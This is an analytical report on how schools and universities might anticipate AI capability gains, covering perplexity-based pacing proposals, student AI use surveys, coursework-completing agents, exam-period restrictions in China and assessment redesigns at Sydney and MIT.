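The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, illustrated how a developer could distort a model's perplexity with an extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives every Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test makes its perplexity infinite, however capable it is otherwise. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect auditors to notice anything so crude but worry about subtler tricks. They also worry that labs would keep discovering better training methods under the limit and use them all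 at once if it were lifted. They still support the proposal, provided a third party judges compliance, because they think almost any real slowdown would help.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress such a limit would miss. The study took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights and fitted

score = a + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date),

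where the score is Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The fitted value of c was 6.9 points a year, which is the improvement among models whose bases predict text equally well. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 per cent of that pace would continue under a fixed limit. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially if a limit pushed labs to put more effort into other methods.

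### What the number would tell an institution

A published perplexity figure could give an institution a rough idea of timing. Going from 0.76 to the range where OpenAI expects new abilities would take about five or six months at the pace Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for OpenAI's models since early 2026, or three or four years at the 2022 to 2025 pace. A university could plan for either pace, but not for a change of pace that came without public warning.

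The figure is much less useful for deciding what to change. Yudkowsky remarked on X that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level, and the table was indeed written afterwards. Pachocki lists the measure's detachment from practical tests as one of its weaknesses. This matters little to Larsen and colleagues, who want development to slow down whatever the next ability is, but an examination board has to know whether the next model will be better at coursework, oral preparation or neither.

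Perplexity would also have misled schools and anyone else who used it to anticipate new capabilities, because it changed little for long periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's figure hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. During those years OpenAI developed its reasoning models and announced its gold-medal score at the IMO.

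Anthropic has also published measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Its paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents them as a way for the public to follow the pace of development. They are useful to a regulator deciding whether a lab is moving too fast, but no more useful to a head teacher than perplexity is.

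Labs could give institutions better information with little effort. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with one prompt each. It could give its next unreleased model a few hundred coursework questions in the same way, have examiners mark the answers without knowing who wrote them, and publish the marks with the number of attempts. OpenAI would not have to release the model, and competitors would learn less from the marks than from the perplexity figures it has already published.

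## Schools and universities in 2025 and 2026: planning for models not yet released

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK, conducted for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. Ninety-five per cent used AI in some way, and 94 per cent had used it for assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. Most used it for explanations or summaries, but 12 per cent had put AI-written text directly into assessed work, compared with 3 per cent in the 2024 survey.

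The College Board, which runs the AP exams, found that about 84 per cent of American high-school students used generative AI for homework in 2025, according to Brief AI's *College Board* (2026). A Common Sense Media survey found that 70 per cent of teenagers used AI for schoolwork, with 63 per cent saying they used it simply to get answers (O'Neill's *70% of teens admit to using AI for schoolwork* (2026)). In autumn 2023, Pew found that 13 per cent of teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. The surveys asked different questions, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap between the 2023 figure and the later ones.

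It is harder to say how much of this is cheating. In Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (2026), American undergraduates reported far more misuse by their classmates than by themselves. People tend to hide their own cheating and may exaggerate other people's, so the true rate is probably between the two. The students also thought that graded take-home work had become more unfair. That belief can do harm even if exaggerated, because an honest student who thinks everyone else is cheating has a reason to cheat too.

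### Agents that complete a course

A student who wants a chatbot to do an assignment has to copy the question in and copy the answer out. AI agents, which are programs that operate websites for their users, remove that step. The student gives the agent a password and an instruction. The agent logs in to the learning platform, where the course's readings, quizzes and assignments are posted, and works through the tasks. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's agent logged in to Canvas, a widely used platform, checked what was due, took a quiz and wrote a short submission.

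In February 2026 the entrepreneur Advait Paliwal released Einstein, an agent that he advertised as able to attend lectures, write papers and take tests in Canvas. When a journalist tried it on a free online statistics course, it finished all eight modules and seven quizzes in under an hour with a perfect score, though it took one quiz 15 times. Paliwal told 404 Media that institutions would change only if somebody confronted them with reality (*What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*). As with GPT-2, a demonstration may persuade people more than a warning, but Paliwal could have shown teachers the same thing with a video of Einstein finishing a course, without offering the program to their students.

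Instructure, which owns Canvas, sent Paliwal a cease-and-desist letter, and he took down the website, according to UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). Other agents remained available. In August, the New York Times reported that some American students were handing whole online courses to them, according to IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026).

These agents do the most damage to courses that exist only online. Anna Mills, who teaches writing at a California community college, told 404 Media that such courses serve people who work full time or raise families and cannot come to a classroom. If employers stop trusting online qualifications, these students lose the value of work they did honestly. A residential university can move its exams back into a supervised room, but requiring online students to take exams in person would exclude some of the people these courses were meant to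 reach.

Learning platforms cannot reliably identify AI agents without help from the companies that make them. Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) explains that an agent uses the student's own account, so its clicks and form entries look like the student's. CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), written for California's community colleges, says that agents can also appear to be an ordinary browser such as Chrome. Blackboard, a rival of Canvas, wants AI companies to adopt a proposed internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures. An agent would attach a code, made with its developer's secret key, to every request it sent. The platform would check the code against a matching public key to confirm that the request came from that company's agent. A college could then decide whether to allow it.

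The scheme depends on the companies' cooperation. An unsigned request might come from a student or from an agent whose developer had declined to sign its requests, so a college could identify some students who used agents but could never be sure that the rest had not.

Instructure has commercial reasons both to welcome AI and to restrict it. It partnered with OpenAI in 2025, and in March 2026 it released its own agent for Canvas, according to On EdTech's *Instructure Releases the IgniteAI Agent*. But in September 2025 it sided with teachers over a "homework help" button in Google's Chrome browser that made it easier to look up a quiz question on the screen. The Verge reported that Google backed down.

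Teachers' bodies have asked AI companies to make it harder to cheat with their products. The Modern Language Association (MLA), which represents teachers of languages and literature, issued a statement in October 2025 after Perplexity and OpenAI released browsers with built-in agents. In MLA's *Educational Technologies and AI Agents* (2025), Mills, who helped draft it, accepts that students will still find ways to cheat but argues that companies shouldn't make fraud easy and cheap and leave teachers to deal with it. The association was responding to products already on sale, so it could not give teachers advance notice of the capability. Its warning still came about ten months before the New York Times described the use of agents for whole courses, which was long enough to add a supervised conversation to many online courses.

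### AI companies and the examination calendar

Chinese companies have shown that they can adjust their products for an exam. The national university entrance exam, the gaokao, begins on the same June day across the country. In June 2025 several companies switched off functions that let users photograph a question and receive an answer. Ding (2025), in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*, named Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi among the affected apps. ByteDance's Doubao still recognised landscapes but rejected exam questions, while Kimi rejected all images, according to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026).

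The companies did it again in 2026. On the morning of 7 June, journalists outside an exam centre in Shenzhen sent Doubao a screenshot of a practice paper. On one phone, a message explained that the function was closed to keep the exam fair and would reopen after each session. On the other, the app rejected the image. Once the exam had begun, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also refused the paper, 伍 and 霍 (2026) reported in *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*

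It is unclear whether the government ordered these restrictions. In late May, Doubao's customer service confirmed that the photo function would close but had received no official notice. Baidu and iFlytek had not received instructions either.

Candidates sit the gaokao under supervision and may not take phones into the room, so the block is only a backup against anyone who smuggles one in. Other users lose a convenience for a few hours. The block does not protect homework, and it would not stop someone running a downloaded model.

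American companies also know when exams take place, but they have mostly used this knowledge to attract customers. OpenAI made its paid ChatGPT subscription free for students during finals in 2025. Google and Perplexity offered free student plans, and Perplexity paid $20 for referrals, according to The Verge. Students can use a free subscription to revise as well as to cheat, so these offers aren't evidence that the companies wanted students to cheat. But they weaken the argument that labs can't be expected to consider the academic year.

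The Chinese approach would work badly for American finals, because each university sets its own dates and many finals are take-home essays. It would work better for AP exams and British A-levels, because exam boards publish their national timetables months ahead and a lab could schedule a short restriction around them.

### What the labs offer schools

Bellwether, an American education consultancy, thinks schools should stop waiting for the labs. Bellwether's *The Leading Indicator* (2026), published on 26 June while Fable 5 was still unavailable, cited the model's launch and recall as an example of AI advancing faster than institutions can respond. Anthropic's recent policy frameworks on advanced AI and on the economy mentioned schools only alongside hospitals and utilities, in lists of critical infrastructure that needs help to withstand biological or computer attacks. OpenAI's policy agenda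 called for AI literacy, access to AI and research on its effects in schools. Bellwether complained that neither company explained how schools should adapt as institutions, and it did not expect them to start.

It advised education leaders to track what the most advanced models can do and to assume that students already have access to them, whatever their school's policy. It also advised leaders to plan for AI together with their other problems, such as falling enrolment, instead of adding it to finished plans.

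It makes sense for schools and universities to assume that AI is more capable than their staff think because, as Bellwether observes, many adults in education still picture it as a free tool they tried more than a year ago. Assuming that students have access to the best models goes further than the surveys, which show that nearly all students use AI but not that they use the best models. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 59 per cent of British students from better-off households generated text with AI, compared with 51 per cent of the rest. Access to the best models is still the safer assumption when setting an assignment, because a few students with the best model are enough to make the marks unfair.

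Bellwether sells advice to the education sector, so it has some interest in making the issue seem urgent. Robinson (2026), in *NEPC Review*, called Bellwether's October 2025 report on measuring AI in education essentially promotional and of little use to policymakers who wanted rigorous evidence. The June newsletter is also an argument with little original data. However, its description of the labs' policy papers is specific enough to check, and the labs' education programmes mostly fit that description.

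In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft partnered with the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, to train teachers in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given their chatbots study modes, which ask students questions before giving an answer, although students can switch them off. Anthropic's Claude Corps will place 1,000 fellows in non-profits, but Bellwether noted that none of the hosts announced so far runs schools. Training and study modes help people with products already on sale, but schools still have to guess what next year's models will do.

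A year into the training partnership, the union's president, Randi Weingarten, set out a 10-point plan with a very different emphasis. The plan would ban AI tools for pupils in elementary schools, remove screens up to second grade and tax technology companies to pay for AI's disruptive effects. A ban for young children has the advantage of not requiring a forecast of what the next model can do, because a seven-year-old can learn to read the same way regardless. The ban would not help with older pupils, who do graded work at home.

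The Center on Reinventing Public Education, a research centre that brings school leaders together to discuss AI, wants schools to lead the change instead of reacting to it. It describes the field as "over-tooled and under-visioned". A district has this problem if it buys a tutoring program before deciding what pupils should learn without one, and a better forecast of the next model would not fix that.

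### Assessments that survive a better model

The University of Sydney has gone furthest in designing assessment that does not depend on how good models are. In 2025 it began dividing assessments into two categories. Students take "secure" assessments under supervision, and the teacher decides whether they may use AI. In "open" assessments, teachers can advise students on how to use AI but cannot forbid it. Danny Liu, who had warned colleagues about GPT-3, helped develop the approach.

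The university gave up on bans it could not enforce. Banning AI in a take-home essay mainly restrains students who follow rules. Under the Sydney system, a degree needs enough secure assessments at important points to show that graduates have the skills the degree certifies, and the rest of the work can be for learning. If a much better model comes out in the middle of term, the secure assessments still measure what students can do themselves, and nobody has to rewrite the rules for the open assessments. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend a similar mix for Britain, with some assessments free of AI and others in which teachers expect students to use it.

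A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned in August 2026 that supervised exams can also displace other work (MIT, 2026). It found that AI could already produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum, including proofs and programming. Many instructors had responded by giving exams more weight. Students then have less reason to spend hours on difficult problem sets, which is how they learn the subject, and a timed exam leaves little time for careful work on a large problem.

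The committee preferred to keep the long project, which students complete outside class, and add an in-person conversation about it. The conversation tests whether a student can explain a choice or adapt it to a new condition, which someone who handed the work to an agent usually cannot do. The main drawback is time. In a course of 200 students, 15-minute conversations take 50 hours, or five hours for each of ten teaching assistants. They add no time if they replace 15 minutes of written marking per student, but they double the marking time if they are added to it. MIT expected to need more teaching assistants and perhaps smaller classes.

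A university could save some of that time by letting AI mark the written part, but many MIT students resented having their work read only by a machine. In *The Making of….Statement on AI and Assessment* (2026), the Modern Language Association's task force also explains why it took a position on replacing human grading with AI.

MIT also suggested that students submit the version history of their documents, since an essay that appears within minutes is suspicious. Version history is a weaker safeguard against agents than a conversation, which is harder to delegate. Reagle, in *Student AI use*, describes how a student could tell an agent to follow the assignment's instructions and write at the uneven pace of a human.

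Princeton's faculty voted in May 2026 to have a proctor at every in-person exam, according to Brief AI. The university had trusted students to sit exams unsupervised since 1893. Proctoring is inexpensive and works against any model a student might bring in on a phone, but it does not protect take-home essays.

There is still little evidence about which of these changes help students learn. One MIT instructor, describing a single course, reported that personalised AI coaches made students much more willing to practise mediating disputes, and that their skills improved. According to The Decoder, a medical-school case study in the British survey report found that students who relied only on AI, without human feedback, performed worst and felt most confident. 广东广播电视台's *追踪2.6万名中学生发现AI使考试成绩下降* (2026) described a study of 26,000 Chinese secondary pupils whose homework marks rose after six to ten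 months of using AI while their closed-book exam marks fell. None of these tested a system like Sydney's. The medical-school and Chinese studies do support having some secure assessments, because students' confidence and homework marks were misleading measures of what they had learned.

Stanford SCALE's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a review that identified more than 800 relevant papers but only 20 high-quality causal studies, none of which tested AI tools for pupils in American schools. Better studies will take time, and a tool's maker may have changed it before researchers finish evaluating it.

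### Months of preparation and days of notice

At MIT, even a small change to curriculum requirements can be slow. Higher Ed Dive quotes the committee's call to let departments experiment without "fixed, multi-committee, year-long review processes". Larger changes take longer. MIT launched a review of its whole undergraduate programme in February 2024 and shared a draft two years later. The *Task Force on the Undergraduate Academic Program Draft Proposal* (2026) acknowledged that MIT's existing governance was in tension with the need to adapt quickly. The final report came out on 22 May 2026, and the faculty still had to vote (Levy and Darmofal, *Final report and next steps*, 2026). GPT-4 was less than a year old when the review began, and OpenAI announced its model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture two days before the final report came out.

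Other institutions work on similar timescales. A task force at the University of Georgia's Terry College of Business (2026) proposed introducing its AI plan over 24 months. England began reviewing its national curriculum in July 2024, and the government planned for schools to start teaching the new version in September 2028.

The table compares these periods with the 13 days' notice of GPT-5.6 and the 131 days, or about 4.3 months, between OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad result and the first downloadable model to match it. The last two columns show how many months late an institution would be if it started work on the day of the announcement. The time for the exam paper is an assumption and runs from first draft to exam day.

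| Change | Months needed | Months late with 13 days' notice | Months late with 131 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum requirements at MIT | About 12 | 12 | 8 |
| A public exam paper (assumed) | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| Terry College's AI plan | 24 | 24 | 20 |
| MIT's undergraduate review, before the vote | 27 | 27 | 23 |
| England's national curriculum | 50 | 50 | 46 |

Ten times as much notice makes little difference to the slower institutions. A lab also could not give schools enough notice by being more open about finished models. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it, and if it had told every school on the first day, all five changes in the table would still have been late. To give an exam board 18 months' notice, OpenAI would have had to describe GPT-4 in September 2021, almost a year before it finished training.

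These institutions therefore have to act on forecasts or make decisions faster. MIT's committee recommended some of both. It asked the faculty to review approval procedures that autumn so that departments could try changes sooner, and it wanted permanent groups to follow developments and revise earlier decisions. The committee took about seven months, from its appointment in January to its report in August, which was much faster than the curriculum review.

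### Objections to planning ahead

A school that plans on a forecast may prepare for the wrong thing. Reagle, a professor writing at the end of the 2025–26 academic year, expected it to be "a year or so" before ordinary people used agents, after which students could have them do whole assignments undetected. As in earlier cases, the ability was easier to foresee than the date. That August, the New York Times reported that some students were already using agents to take entire courses. The forecast may yet prove right about most students, but a college that relied on it and waited until 2027 would have been late.

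A school can allow for this by making changes that would be worthwhile anyway. Talking with a student about an essay helps a teacher find out what the student understood, even if agents turn out to be less popular than expected. Software designed to catch one kind of agent is a much riskier purchase, because it loses its value as soon as that agent changes.

Schools also have more urgent problems. Bellwether listed test scores below those of a decade ago, shrinking budgets and possible school closures, and admitted that asking schools to adapt to more new technology in these circumstances "seems naive and bordering on tone-deaf". Many schools have not finished adapting to the models of 2023. Only 40 per cent of American educators in a survey cited by Robinson said their district had told them its AI policies. In autumn 2024, 67 per cent of low-poverty districts had trained teachers in AI,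 compared with 39 per cent of high-poverty ones, according to RAND figures in Brief AI. Getting Down to Facts' *Artificial Intelligence, Learning, and the Future of California Schools* found that most of the state's schools lacked the guidance, training and capacity to use AI well.

Some schools can respond quickly to new AI tools. Education Next's *The Trailblazing School on the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes WLA, a school with many pupils from low-income households, whose leaders began discussing and testing AI tools within days of ChatGPT's release. But WLA already had extensive experience of teaching technology. Expecting every school to follow AI developments as closely would mostly widen the gap between schools with spare staff and those without. A state education department or an exam board could track developments for all of them and send each school a page of advice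 before the summer.

Constant revision hurts learning as well as budgets. Teachers get better at a course by teaching it several times, and AI rules that varied between instructors were already confusing students at MIT. The committee wanted faster experiments but also warned against losing the curriculum's long-term coherence. A mathematics course that changes its content every year to suit the latest model may no longer prepare students for the next course.

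Colleges that teach AI face this problem most directly. Armesto (2026), in *'Question of our time'*, found that more institutions in Georgia were making AI classes compulsory while looking for ways to protect critical thinking. A class on the menus and prompts of a 2026 product will be out of date before a first-year student graduates. MIT's list of what students should learn includes several skills that ought to last longer, such as specifying a problem clearly, checking an answer and recognising when not to use AI. Students also need to know the subject to check an answer.

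There is a case for keeping much of the existing curriculum. In Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's survey, 92 per cent of students agreed that AI use harms writing, and Stephenson and Armstrong want universities to keep teaching essay writing, particularly to students who have come to depend on AI. But some old skills may no longer be worth the time they take. MIT's committee asked whether most students still need to write complex programs by hand, and AI tools now let students in MIT's advanced software course build far more realistic systems in one term. A better model can justify dropping a skill from a course, but teachers can judge whether it does only after deciding what the course is for.

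The case for planning ahead is therefore much stronger for assessment than for content. A better model can suddenly invalidate a take-home exam, but the causes of the First World War remain worth knowing. An exam board could fix the content of a two-year course at the start and set the assessment conditions, such as supervision and permitted tools, each spring for the following school year. It would have to tell schools from the beginning that the conditions could change each year, so that pupils did not start a piece of coursework under one set of conditions and finish it under another. Thirteen days' notice in July would still be too little to change that year's conditions, but the board could change them the following spring instead of waiting for the next version of the course.
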